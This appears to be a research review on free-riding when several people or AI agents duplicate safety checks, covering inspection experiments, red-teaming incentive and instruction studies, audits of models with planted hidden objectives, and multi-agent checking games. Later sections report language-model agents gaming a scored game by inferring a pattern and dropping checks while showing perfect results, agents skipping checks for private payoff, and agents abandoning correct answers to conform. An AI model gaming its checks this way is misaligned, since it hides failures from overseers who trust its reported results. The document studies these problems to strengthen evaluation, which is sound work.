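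The three groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered 87% to 90% of its area. People working alone found 40% of the letters. First inspectors found 50% and second inspectors 46%, though these differences may be due to chance. Together, the pairs found 71%. They also raised more false alarms, but only three in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

The pairs found 71% of the letters, more than the 64% or so that two independent inspectors would find together if each found 40%. They did better because the people in them happened to find more letters individually, at rates of 50% and 46%. Two independent inspectors with those rates would find about 73% together, so the first and second inspectors missed the same letters only slightly more often than they would by chance.

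Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a less encouraging result from Wolfe and colleagues. When two people searched the same images for rare targets, the pair missed about as many as the better searcher did alone. Whether a second person helps may therefore depend on how much the targets vary in difficulty, as well as on effort.

Cymek chose the sample size to detect large differences between groups, so the blinded experiment could have missed a small amount of loafing, though the group averages showed no sign of it. Participants in all three groups also strongly agreed that they had put in maximum effort, and those with a partner denied relying on that partner so they could rest.

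One possible reason for the lack of loafing is that a second check was more useful in the letter search than in the chemical-plant experiment of 2016. A careful person searching for letters still missed half of them, while one diligent person in the plant experiment could verify a diagnosis with near certainty, which made a second check almost worthless. It may also matter whether partners work at the same time or in sequence. Hiding the results can't be the whole explanation, because partners in the plant experiment couldn't see each other's checks either and still eased off. Having no other tasks to do can't explain it either, since Cymek and Manzey's participants were also busy with other tasks.

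### When the second inspector sees the first one's marks

In the non-blinded experiment, Cymek told first inspectors that a second person would see their marks. Second inspectors saw images that a script had marked. In the first three quarters of the experiment, the script marked every E and nothing else. In the last quarter it marked nothing, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly become tired, so second inspectors had nine unmarked letters to find. Each group had 19 people.

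| Group | Seconds per image | Area uncovered | False alarms | Letters found in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 89% | 1.6 | 36% |
| First inspectors | 8.9 | 91% | 3.8 | 44% |
| Second inspectors | 7.0 | 87% | 0.4 | 34% |
| Pairs combined | 16.0 | 98% | 4.3 | 67% |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gap arose because first inspectors took 17% longer than people working alone. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits the idea that people are more careful when somebody will see what they overlooked. Second inspectors were only 8% faster than people working alone, which could well be chance, so the experiment is not clear evidence of loafing.

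Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms than either other group. They had seen a partner who never missed a letter, so they had good reason to doubt any E the partner had not marked. Their ratings suggest that they knew they were working differently. They agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had put in as much effort as they would have alone (5.2 compared with 6.1 on a seven-point scale), though this difference also fell just short of significance. Cymek thinks they may have deliberately adopted a "quick-check mentality", in which case management could change it by changing the instructions.

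The pairs still found many more letters than people working alone. They found 67%, close to the 70% that blinded pairs found in the last quarter of their experiment, so neither arrangement was clearly better. But these pairs were artificial, because the second inspectors were responding to a script that found every letter for most of the session, while the real first inspectors found fewer than half. If the second inspectors had seen the real marks, they might have noticed how much their partner was missing and searched harder.

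Cymek and Manzey's non-blinded experiment produced a much larger effect. Second inspectors who followed a highly reliable partner checked substantially less than people working alone and missed more of the defects that the partner had overlooked. They didn't use the time they saved to do more on the other task, for which they alone were responsible, so they seem to have worked less. Even so, pairs found more defects than individuals.

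### How good the partner seems to be

In Conte and Jacobs' experiment, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. People who followed a less reliable colleague did not reduce their effort. Williams and Karau reported in 1991 that people may even work harder than they would alone to make up for a partner who performs badly, an effect psychologists call social compensation.

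People seem to be influenced more by what they see of a partner's work than by the partner's reputation. Cymek describes an experiment in which participants looked for cracks and other defects in ultrasound images of a copper component. Some learned beforehand that the first inspector was highly experienced, and others only that there was another inspector. Both groups found about the same number of defects. The supposed expert had caught only 66% of the defects, and the participants could tell because they kept finding ones the expert had missed.

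An evaluation team seldom gets this kind of correction. If one team with a good reputation reports that a model is clean, a second team learns that the report was wrong only if it finds a flaw itself. Serious flaws are rare and hard to find, so a team could keep an undeserved reputation through many models.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with a robot arm. Forty-two students looked for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Those in the team group saw the robot hold a camera over some boards and then received images on which it had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark.

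People who worked with the robot spent as much time on each image as people who worked alone, and they uncovered as much of it with the mouse. But they found an average of only 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot paid less attention to what they uncovered. The evidence is not strong, since the reported test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. If the effect is real, managers would have trouble measuring effort from logs, because a record of which transcripts an evaluator opened, and for how long, would not show this kind of difference in attention.

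### When there is almost never anything to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an experiment with 141 participants in which the hit rate, corrected for false alarms, was 58% when half of the images contained a target and 40% when one in ten did.

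Rarity could cause this in two ways. People might become worse at telling a target from its background, or they might demand more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from the background did not change reliably. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and usable data could be obtained for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

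A team can therefore miss more flaws without working any less. An evaluator who has read thousands of harmless transcripts might notice a model's oddly evasive answer but dismiss it as a glitch. The same evaluator might have reported it in a week when several other models had turned out to be deceptive.

This effect could also explain some of the apparent loafing behind a reliable partner. People who worked with the robot, and second inspectors in Cymek's non-blinded experiment, checked 240 images, none of which contained a target that their partner had missed. Cymek's second inspectors also raised very few false alarms, which looks more like reluctance to report than laziness. If so, promising individual feedback might help less than showing people that their partner does miss things. Cymek suggests training new screeners behind a first inspector who is good but not perfect, so they learn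 that a second look is useful. An AI developer could do something similar by occasionally removing a real finding from the first team's report before the second team sees it.

Feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, participants instead expected individual feedback only at the end, on how well they had done their job. A manager who confirms each clean report would be giving the less helpful, case-by-case kind.

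Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace a second inspector. In the ordinary arrangement, two people independently searched every image for a letter that appeared in 4% of them, and a third person settled disagreements. In the alternative, only one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

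With the planted targets, people searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image contained nothing, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. They probably found more of the real targets, but they seem to have raised more false alarms too. A second experiment with images that looked more like tumours gave a similar result. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and did not recommend a clinical trial.

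This result is less disappointing for a developer than for breast screening. One inspector with planted targets did about as well as two without them, for the same amount of work, and planted targets also show how diligent the inspector is, which adding a second team does not. A false alarm about an AI model usually takes up a few days of some engineers' time, whereas one in breast screening frightens a patient. But Chen and Howe planted targets in about four images out of ten, far more often than a developer could doctor whole models.

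### Comparing the results with the models

In the models, efforts are strategic substitutes when people ease off behind a reliable partner and work harder behind a weak one. The chemical-plant experiment also suggests this pattern, although the effect was smaller than the simplest model predicts. In that model, a person who checks 78% of diagnoses when working alone would check 44% with an equally motivated partner, whereas the participants checked 59%.

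The model can match this figure if people also have a reason to work that does not depend on the partner, such as pride or a wish to do what the experimenter asked. This reason corresponds to the term s in the earlier combined condition, where it stood for the credit a team receives for finding a flaw itself. The model matches the figure if about 42% of a participant's motivation was to have somebody check the diagnosis and 58% was to check it personally. One result can't confirm this split, but it gives an idea of the scale.

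The blinded letter search does not look like a case of strategic substitutes. If participants had cared only about whether somebody found each letter, the model predicts that their success rate would have fallen from 40% to 28% when they had a partner. Instead, it stayed the same or rose. A strong personal motive could also explain this. If nine tenths of their motivation did not depend on the partner, the predicted rate would fall only from 40% to 38%, a drop too small to detect with groups of 20 people.

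First inspectors in the non-blinded experiment worked at least as hard as they would have alone, and probably harder. A model in which people only want the target found predicts instead that they would leave some of the work to the second inspector. They behaved more like the teams that fear being shown up. Second inspectors did not have this worry because nobody was going to check their work. A developer that has one team review another's work may therefore get more effort from the team under review, but should not assume that the reviewers feel the same pressure.

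The experiments varied whether there was a partner, how good that partner seemed, whether the second person saw the first one's marks and whether people expected feedback on their own work. None varied how burdensome the task was for the partner, which is the main change in the models. A partner whose work becomes harder will probably find less, so people might respond as they do to a weak partner. But they can respond only if they notice the change, as the students in Healy and Pate's study did. Psychologists could test this with Cymek's letter search by giving one partner a smaller sharpening window and telling the other about it in half of the pairs.

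### From an hour of searching to an evaluation team

The participants in the Berlin experiments were mostly students and worked for about one to two hours. In the studies that paid cash, they received 15 or 20 euros regardless of how many targets they found. Larger rewards might have changed the results, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. Evaluators, by contrast, have careers at stake, and many care about the outcome. They also work for weeks, which is long enough to become bored or start relying on another team.

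The participants also knew what they were looking for, whereas an evaluator searching for unexpected behaviour has to decide what counts as a flaw, and two teams may have quite different ideas about where to look. According to Cymek, people loaf less on difficult tasks because they feel that their contribution doesn't merely duplicate someone else's. Open-ended red teaming may therefore suffer less from loafing than running standard tasks that another team has already run.

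Cymek expects that loafing may be stronger in real workplaces, because people in a laboratory usually assume that somebody is watching them. But according to the title of a 2022 paper by Hüffmeier and colleagues, listed in University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, group members in field settings often show effort gains instead of social loafing. The Münster researchers have found such gains both inside and outside the laboratory, mainly when people feel that others depend on them. A team has good reason to feel this way if it is the only one testing a model for dangerous biology, and less reason if it knows that two others are running the same tests.

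The experiments also provide little evidence about larger groups of checkers. Cymek warns that a third inspector could increase loafing, and Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Members of a single evaluation team may also rely on one another, even before they consider what the other teams are doing.

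## Experiments with red teamers and language-model agents

The Berlin participants looked for letters, cracks and faulty diagnoses. A few recent studies use tasks closer to an evaluation team's work. In some, people or AI agents look for faults in language models. In others, AI agents decide whether to check something on another agent's behalf, which matters because developers increasingly hand evaluation work to such agents.

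### Paying red teamers for novelty

An organisation that pays for every successful attack may pay for the same attack many times. In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tried paying people for attacks that were new as well as successful. The paper is an unfinished draft that lacks many of its tables, but it reports results from two experiments run in April and July 2025.

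The researchers recruited 521 people for the first experiment and 554 for the second, all in the United States. Elsewhere the draft mentions only "over 200 participants", so it is unclear how many people the results cover. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B, a small language model, and tried to make it produce harassing messages. Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment, and scored its novelty by how much it differed from the most similar earlier reply in the same group.

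The control group earned a bonus in proportion to the harassment score and never saw the novelty score. The novelty group saw both scores and earned a bonus in proportion to their product. In April the novelty score ran from 0 to 1, so the novelty group earned no more than the control group for equally harassing replies. In July it ran from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much. For example, for a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score 30% of the way up its range, the control group earned 0.8 of the full bonus in both months, while the novelty group earned 0.24 in April and 1.04 in July.

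Rehse and colleagues scored both groups on harassment multiplied by novelty, which they also used to set the novelty group's pay. The control group still scored higher on average in both experiments, with one-sided p-values of 0.025 and 0.037. The novelty group's replies were less harassing, and its best replies were hardly more novel. The researchers think people struggled to pursue two goals at once. Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, however, the novelty group's were significantly more novel in both experiments. Novelty pay may therefore work better with skilled red teamers than with online panel members, many of whom could barely get a harassing reply.

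The two groups did not differ significantly in how many messages they sent or how much text they produced, whether the novelty rule lowered or raised their pay. The novelty group's messages were slightly more varied and covered different ground, so the pay rule changed where people searched, but it did not visibly change how much they did. Message counts are a crude measure of effort, though, for the reasons Kaur gives. Participants also didn't know that another group worked under a different pay rule.

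The novelty bonus makes one red teamer's reward depend on the others' work. As earlier participants use up ideas, later participants earn less for the same attack, so their efforts should be strategic substitutes. Researchers could test this by comparing how many messages early and late participants sent. The novelty group also tended to drift towards the same topics, perhaps because people have similar ideas about what is unusual. If management tells evaluation teams to look where nobody else has looked, they may all choose the same unusual topics.

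### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length and the incentives offered. These incentives included fixed payments, prizes and appeals to contribute to AI safety.

The researchers then ran simulations with a language model as the attacker and no human participants. They took instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The attacking model generated 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, and another model judged which had succeeded.

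| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Name a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower kind of harm | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The attacking model and its method were the same throughout, so diligence can't explain why attacks based on instructions with examples succeeded 50% more often than the others. A head of safety who compared two teams by their successful attacks might conclude that one was lazier, when it had only received worse instructions.

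The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Both features came with the five original sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may explain the difference, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. They varied the level of detail experimentally, and its effect depended on the harm and the target. On the well-guarded model GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only that broad category. The rate fell to 5.3% when the instructions specified a recipe for the poison ricin, probably because this triggered refusals. Human red teamers might be less sensitive to wording, since they can ask what an instruction means or ignore it.

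If several teams receive the same instructions, poor wording could make them all miss the same flaws, just as a fault in a shared grader could. A developer could word the instructions differently for each team with almost no effort.

### Several teams and one hidden objective

The experiment by Marks and colleagues mentioned at the start was Anthropic's auditing game, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It resembles the situation at a developer with several evaluation teams because all the teams examined the same model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the hidden objective was to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The teams could question the model, study its internal workings or search its training data. The successful teams identified both the objective and the particular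 biases. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the team that failed did not have.

A manager learns little about a team's effort when it fails without access to the training data. In an invented example, a hard-working team finds the objective 90% of the time with the data and 10% of the time without it, while a careless team finds it 50% and 5% of the time. If a manager thinks the two kinds of team are equally common and then sees one fail, the chance that it was careless rises from 50% to 83% if it had the data, but only to 51% if it didn't. A manager can learn much more about diligence by comparing teams that have the same access.

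Even then, a game with one model and a handful of teams can't separate effort from skill and luck. It also can't show whether any team eased off because others were investigating too. Testing that would require some teams to believe they were the only one.

A larger collection of models with planted flaws would help, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattering deference to users. The models do not reveal these behaviours when asked directly. The researchers also built an AI agent that investigates the models with a choice of tools, so they could compare the tools with the same investigator.

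The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, and extra training against confession further increased the difficulty. A developer that planted flaws to compare its teams would therefore need to give them equally difficult models. The models would also need to be new, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released theirs publicly and a team might recognise them.

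### AI agents that check for each other

When AI agents do the investigating, the developer needs to know whether they also work less when someone else gets the benefit. Dane Malenfant of McGill University tests this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, a text game based on Holmstrom's theory of joint work.

In the basic version, two agents each have a case with several options. Every option has a visible value, but one is secretly unsafe, and only the agent's partner can find out which. In the first stage, each agent either answers a simple question about its own work for a reward or gives up that reward to check its partner's case. An agent that has checked can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, each agent chooses an option, and the right choice is the most valuable safe one.

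The game's score is

0.35·L + 0.15·F + 0.50·T − k·Q

where L is the share of agents that answered their own question correctly, F is the share that made the right final choice, and Q is the share that checked. T is 1 if every final choice was right and 0 otherwise. The cost of checking, k, is normally 0.10.

If both agents check and use the warnings correctly, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If neither checks, each gets 0.35. If only one checks, it gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Checking is therefore the better choice only for an agent that is at least 90% sure its partner will check too.

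Each agent does a different check and the team reward requires all of them, so the agents' efforts are strategic complements, as in the weakest-link case. The game more closely models a developer whose teams each cover a different risk than one whose teams all look for the same flaw.

Malenfant raised the cost of checking for both agents together, so the game does not test how an agent responds when only its partner's cost rises. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, checked 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Above 0.15, an agent that cares only about its own payoff gains by leaving the checking to its partner. Two agents that both check are better off than two that don't until the cost reaches 0.30. Sol's behaviour changed near 0.30, perhaps because the game scores the group as a whole.

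### Checking at a private loss

A separate test isolates the agent's own incentive. A script makes the partner check every time, and Malenfant varies α, the share of the team reward that goes to the agent under test. The reward for the pair is worth 1 in total, and the agent gets its share only if it checks. To do so, it must give up 0.35 and pay k. Its gain from checking is therefore

α − 0.35 − k

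and an agent that maximises its own payoff should start to check when its share reaches 0.35 + k. With a cost of 0.10, the switching point is 0.45. At a share of 0.40, the agent would lose 0.05 by checking, although its partner would gain far more than that.

Malenfant ran 3,015 of these decisions for each of five models, covering nine costs from 0 to 0.40. Three models switched close to the predicted share. Their average error over the nine costs was 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At a cost of 0.10, Sol switched at a share of 0.438, Nemotron at 0.474 and Claude at 0.421.

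The models behaved very differently in the 1,395 decisions where checking meant a private loss. Sol and Nemotron never checked, while Opus checked in 46.3% of them, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in 70.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5 in 97.9%. Muse and Fable checked more than half the time at every combination of share and cost, so they have no switching point to compare with the prediction.

These models understood the arithmetic, since all five identified the higher-scoring action at least 99.7% of the time when Malenfant asked. In its written explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that it would lose points by checking, then declined to risk the other agent's safety to keep them. Opus was less consistent. It checked in only 14.8% of decisions just below the switching point, so it must have checked more often in some cases where the private loss was larger. The explanations fit the behaviour, but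 a model's stated reason is not necessarily what caused its choice.

How often Fable checked depended heavily on the setting. In the full game, where the partner made its own decisions, it checked only 26.7% of the time at a cost of 0.10 and never at 0.40. This may be because a check could be wasted in the full game, whereas the script guaranteed success to any agent that checked. A developer shouldn't assume that an agent that checks conscientiously in one test will do so in another.

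Checking is also useless if the result doesn't reach the agent that needs it. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, checked 77.8% of the time, so it would have looked like one of the more diligent models to someone counting checks in a log. But a correct warning led to the right choice in only 9.2% of cases.

### Groups of up to ten agents

Malenfant also tested four of the models in larger groups. The agents form a ring in which each can check only the next one's case, so every case still depends on one particular agent. In the table, "success" means every agent made the right final choice.

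| Agents | Sol: checks / success | Opus: checks / success | Muse: checks / success | Nemotron: checks / success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 78% | 48% / 18% | 37% / 16% |
| 3 | 100% / 100% | 74% / 31% | 33% / 2% | 46% / 13% |
| 5 | 97% / 87% | 38% / 2% | 27% / 0% | 41% / 0% |
| 10 | 96% / 69% | 15% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 44% / 0% |

Sol was almost as diligent in a group of ten as in a pair. Its success rate fell mainly because all ten final choices had to be right. If each is right 96% of the time, all ten are right about 66% of the time, close to the 69% that Malenfant observed. Nemotron didn't consistently check less in larger groups either, but it checked too rarely for a large group to succeed.

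Opus's fall from 90% to 15% resembles the drop in effort that psychologists find in larger groups, but the incentive is different because an Opus agent cannot count on another agent to do its check. In a group of ten, it can instead expect that at least one of the other nine will fail to check, in which case its own check earns nothing. At the usual cost, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should check in a pair if its partner checks at least 90% of the time. In a group of ten, each of the other agents would have to check about 98.8% of the time. Longer instructions and more cases to track may also have contributed, and Muse in particular increasingly failed to answer in the required format.

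### Perfect results without checking

The most troubling result came when models tried to improve their scores. Malenfant used a method called GEPA, in which a model reviews its own earlier games and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. Afterward, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Muse had found that the most valuable option in the standard version of the game is always the unsafe one. The instructions don't mention this, but it can be inferred from the scores of many games. In all three of its rewritten sets of instructions, Muse included a rule to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next best. This rule gives the right answer every time without any checking.

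Malenfant then changed the game while keeping the instructions fixed. When an option's safety was no longer related to its value, Muse's success fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, it fell to zero, because the rule made Muse pass over the best option, which was now safe. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two versions.

Opus's results show even more clearly why good outcomes don't prove diligence. Opus also rewrote its instructions three times, and all three versions reached 100% success, although one checked every time and the other two almost never did. Anyone who saw only the success rates would have rated them equally. When Malenfant changed the pattern, the version that checked stayed at 100%, and the other two failed as Muse had.

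An evaluation team could take the same shortcut without any bad intent. If one set of tasks exposed the last six dangerous models, the team might run only that set and still be right about the seventh. Its record would be excellent until a model appeared with a different kind of flaw. Planted flaws have the same weakness if management always hides them in similar places, because the team learns where to look.

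Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT, trains the models on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so a model can't solve every game in a set by relying on a visible pattern. A check is rewarded only if it improves the result in all of them. With this training, Muse and Opus always checked and always succeeded in all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B, for example, checked 99% of the time in the standard game, but its teams succeeded only 42% of the time, because warnings still didn't get through or didn't affect the final choice. A developer could apply the idea to its evaluators by giving them pairs of models that differ only in whether they contain the planted flaw.

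This training can also produce useless checks. In the version where the least valuable option is unsafe, an agent can take the best-looking option without checking. Opus still checked every time, although its checks never improved the result.

### Penalties on the agent under inspection

An agent's incentive to check also depends on how its colleagues' rewards affect the number of faults. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to inspect the answers. The solver gains g from giving a bad answer and loses D if an audit catches it. The auditor earns R for each bad answer it catches. It pays a for every audit and loses f if the answer turns out to be good. When neither can do better by changing its behaviour,

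share of good answers = (R − a) / (R + f)

share of answers audited = g / D

Suppose R and D are 1, a and f are 0.2, and g is 0.3. The solver then gives good answers 67% of the time, and the auditor inspects 30% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate to 15% but leaves the share of good answers at 67%, because the lower audit rate offsets the larger penalty. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch raises the share of good answers to 82%. If a developer punishes its training teams more severely for dangerous flaws, its evaluators might therefore search less because they expect to find fewer flaws.

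Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning agents do not generally settle at this balance, so they let a controller keep adjusting the rewards. This reduced made-up answers by as much as 52% when they trained one small language model to write code and another, the auditor, to check it. They measured the quality of the answers rather than the auditor's effort, and they use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

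### Agents that see other agents' answers

An AI agent may abandon a correct answer after seeing other agents' conclusions. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models tasks along with incorrect conclusions attributed to up to five other models. Two such conclusions reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 100% to 43% on one set of tasks and from 100% to 23% on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected.

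Shehata and Li call this "cognitive loafing", but much of it looks more like conformity. In one setting, the reasoning was valid 68% of the time but the final answer was right only 23% of the time, so the model had often reasoned correctly and then discarded its conclusion. Accuracy fell further when the supposed colleagues came from the same model family. A developer that uses several AI evaluators could avoid the problem by hiding their conclusions from each other, as in a blinded second check, and could use different models for some of them. Real colleagues would often be right, so the loss in practice should be smaller.

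Adding agents can bring little benefit even when none of them reduces its effort. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits the same curve to human groups and to language models that debate a question. On that curve, ten people achieve between about three and eight times as much as one person, but ten debating models achieve at most 1.35 times as much as one. The paper describes the similarity as structural and does not claim that the models put in less effort. Copies of one model may simply repeat each other's mistakes.

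### Stated payoffs and salaried teams

Malenfant's agents knew exactly what they would give up to make a check and what they would receive for it. A salaried evaluator has to guess how much a finding would help her career, whether management would act on it, and how hard the other teams are looking. She may not think of her work as a trade-off. The close match between Sol's choices and the formula is therefore weak evidence about whether people would switch at a similar point.

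Another difference is that a model loses points for checking because the game's rules deduct them, while an evaluator gets tired, bored or behind on other work. Sol stopped checking below the predicted share because its instructions specified its payoff and it acted on them. This is evidence that the model follows a stated objective, but not that it finds checking burdensome.

A check in the game always reveals the hazard at once, whereas an evaluator's diligence is mostly in deciding whether to continue a search that has found nothing. Evaluators also work with the same colleagues from one release to the next, so a team that has let others down may face consequences later.

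The results apply more directly to AI agents that do evaluation work, though a developer would rarely give such an agent a table of payoffs. Without a table, the agent's diligence would depend on what its training had rewarded, which could include finishing quickly. A developer can study an agent's diligence much more easily than its staff's. It could give hundreds of copies of an agent the same model with a planted flaw, tell half of them that another agent is also testing it, and compare how long the two groups search and how often they find the flaw.

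## Field evidence from other organisations that duplicate checks

Nuclear plants, software companies, accounting firms and hospitals often have two or more people check the same thing. These people are trained, do the job for years and may face serious consequences if they miss a problem, so they have more in common with evaluation teams than students in laboratory experiments do. But researchers can seldom choose who checks what, and they rarely measure effort directly. Most count errors, delays or fees, which depend on many things besides effort.

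### Guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. Any new guard might be working for the terrorists, and a single insider could disable the whole defence. This is a common-mode failure, like a broken grader that all teams share. Guards may also do less because they expect their colleagues to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. Finally, managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work, which he calls overcompensation.

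An AI developer that adds an evaluation team could run into all three problems. The new team may need access to the model without its safeguards, so more people could leak it. The existing teams may put in less effort. Management may also feel safe enough to cut each team's testing time from three weeks to two.

Sagan's argument was theoretical. His shirking calculation, which Cymek and colleagues cite, assumes that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that no public data show how strong such effects are, and that other assumptions lead to very different conclusions. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness under Sagan's assumption and Bunn's three alternatives, combining guards in the same way as independent evaluation teams.

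| Effect of each further guard on everyone's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 5 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% | 56% | 0% |
| Falls by 15% of its current value | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Falls by 5% of its current value | 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Starts at 10% and rises by a fifth | 10% | 23% | 37% | 69% | 82% |

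Bunn finds a proportional fall in diligence more plausible than Sagan's fixed one, because facilities around the world employ many guards and their managers evidently don't think that six guards achieve nothing. In the two-team model, each added team also reduces diligence by less than the one before, but a second team can still do harm when searching takes little effort, so theory alone can't settle whether adding a team helps.

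Bunn's last alternative, in which guards become more effective as their number grows, is plausible. Guards at some US plants told the Project on Government Oversight that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, an evaluation team with three weeks to test a powerful model alone might feel that serious work is pointless, but try harder if a second team made the job look possible.

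Bunn adds reasons why hurried expansion can lower quality even if nobody shirks. Existing guards work overtime and get tired, new recruits receive less vetting and training, and companies hold down pay to cover the cost. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some US plants. A developer that doubles its evaluation staff before a big release could have the same problems, and anyone who compared diligence before and after the hiring might wrongly blame free-riding.

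Bunn recommends using data from mock attacks, in which both sides carry harmless laser weapons, to assess how well guard forces actually perform. The guards know when a mock attack is happening, so the data probably don't show any shirking. A developer that announces which model contains a planted flaw would have the same problem.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security falls short of what they want. The results supported two of the three mechanisms, common-mode failure and social shirking, but only common-mode failure made security decline. The number of guards outgrew management's ability to supervise them, more infiltrators got in, and managers responded by hiring even more guards. Shirking alone made the force inefficient, and it worsened the insider problem because managers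 needed more guards. Overcompensation, the third mechanism, did not make the system backfire but left it more exposed to insiders.

The result for shirking depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions about how effective guards are. Ten guards are fully effective, 12 are 70% effective, 15 are 60% effective and 20 or more are 55% effective. On these numbers, an organisation needs about 17 guards to get the protection of ten fully effective ones. Twelve guards provide as much protection as 8.4 fully effective ones, so the site is less secure with twelve guards than with ten. Further hiring eventually makes up for this loss, because effectiveness never falls below 55%.

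Ghaffarzadegan proposes expanding supervision along with the guard force. A head of safety who has time to read samples of three teams' transcripts may not have time for six, so adding teams could make effort harder to observe as well as easier to withhold.

### A named reviewer at Meta

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of shared responsibility at Meta, where at least one other engineer must accept a code change before it moves towards release. The engineer who wrote the change can ask a particular colleague or a whole team to review it. When a team is asked, each member may assume that someone else will do the review, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Because one acceptance is enough, the situation resembles the volunteer's dilemma that Healy and Pate studied.

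The trial ran in spring 2023 with about 12,500 authors, split evenly into two groups. In one group, a review request to a team worked as before. In the other, software also named one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it rated most suitable. This cut time in review by a statistically significant 11.6%. Time in review counts only the periods when a change is under review or waiting for review.

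Rigby and colleagues also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each code change, a guardrail measure that they did not want to worsen. It showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.37). After an engineer complained that the new requests would take time away from other reviews, the researchers checked code changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant slowdown.

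Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the authors explain the result. But the software made one person responsible, sent the request directly to that person and picked somebody likely to know the author's work or the code. Any of these could have sped up the review.

The trial also didn't measure how many defects reviewers found. A faster review isn't necessarily more thorough, and the experiment with the inspection robot suggested that unchanged viewing time doesn't show that reviewers paid the same attention. An author who would notice a late review may never find out that a review was careless.

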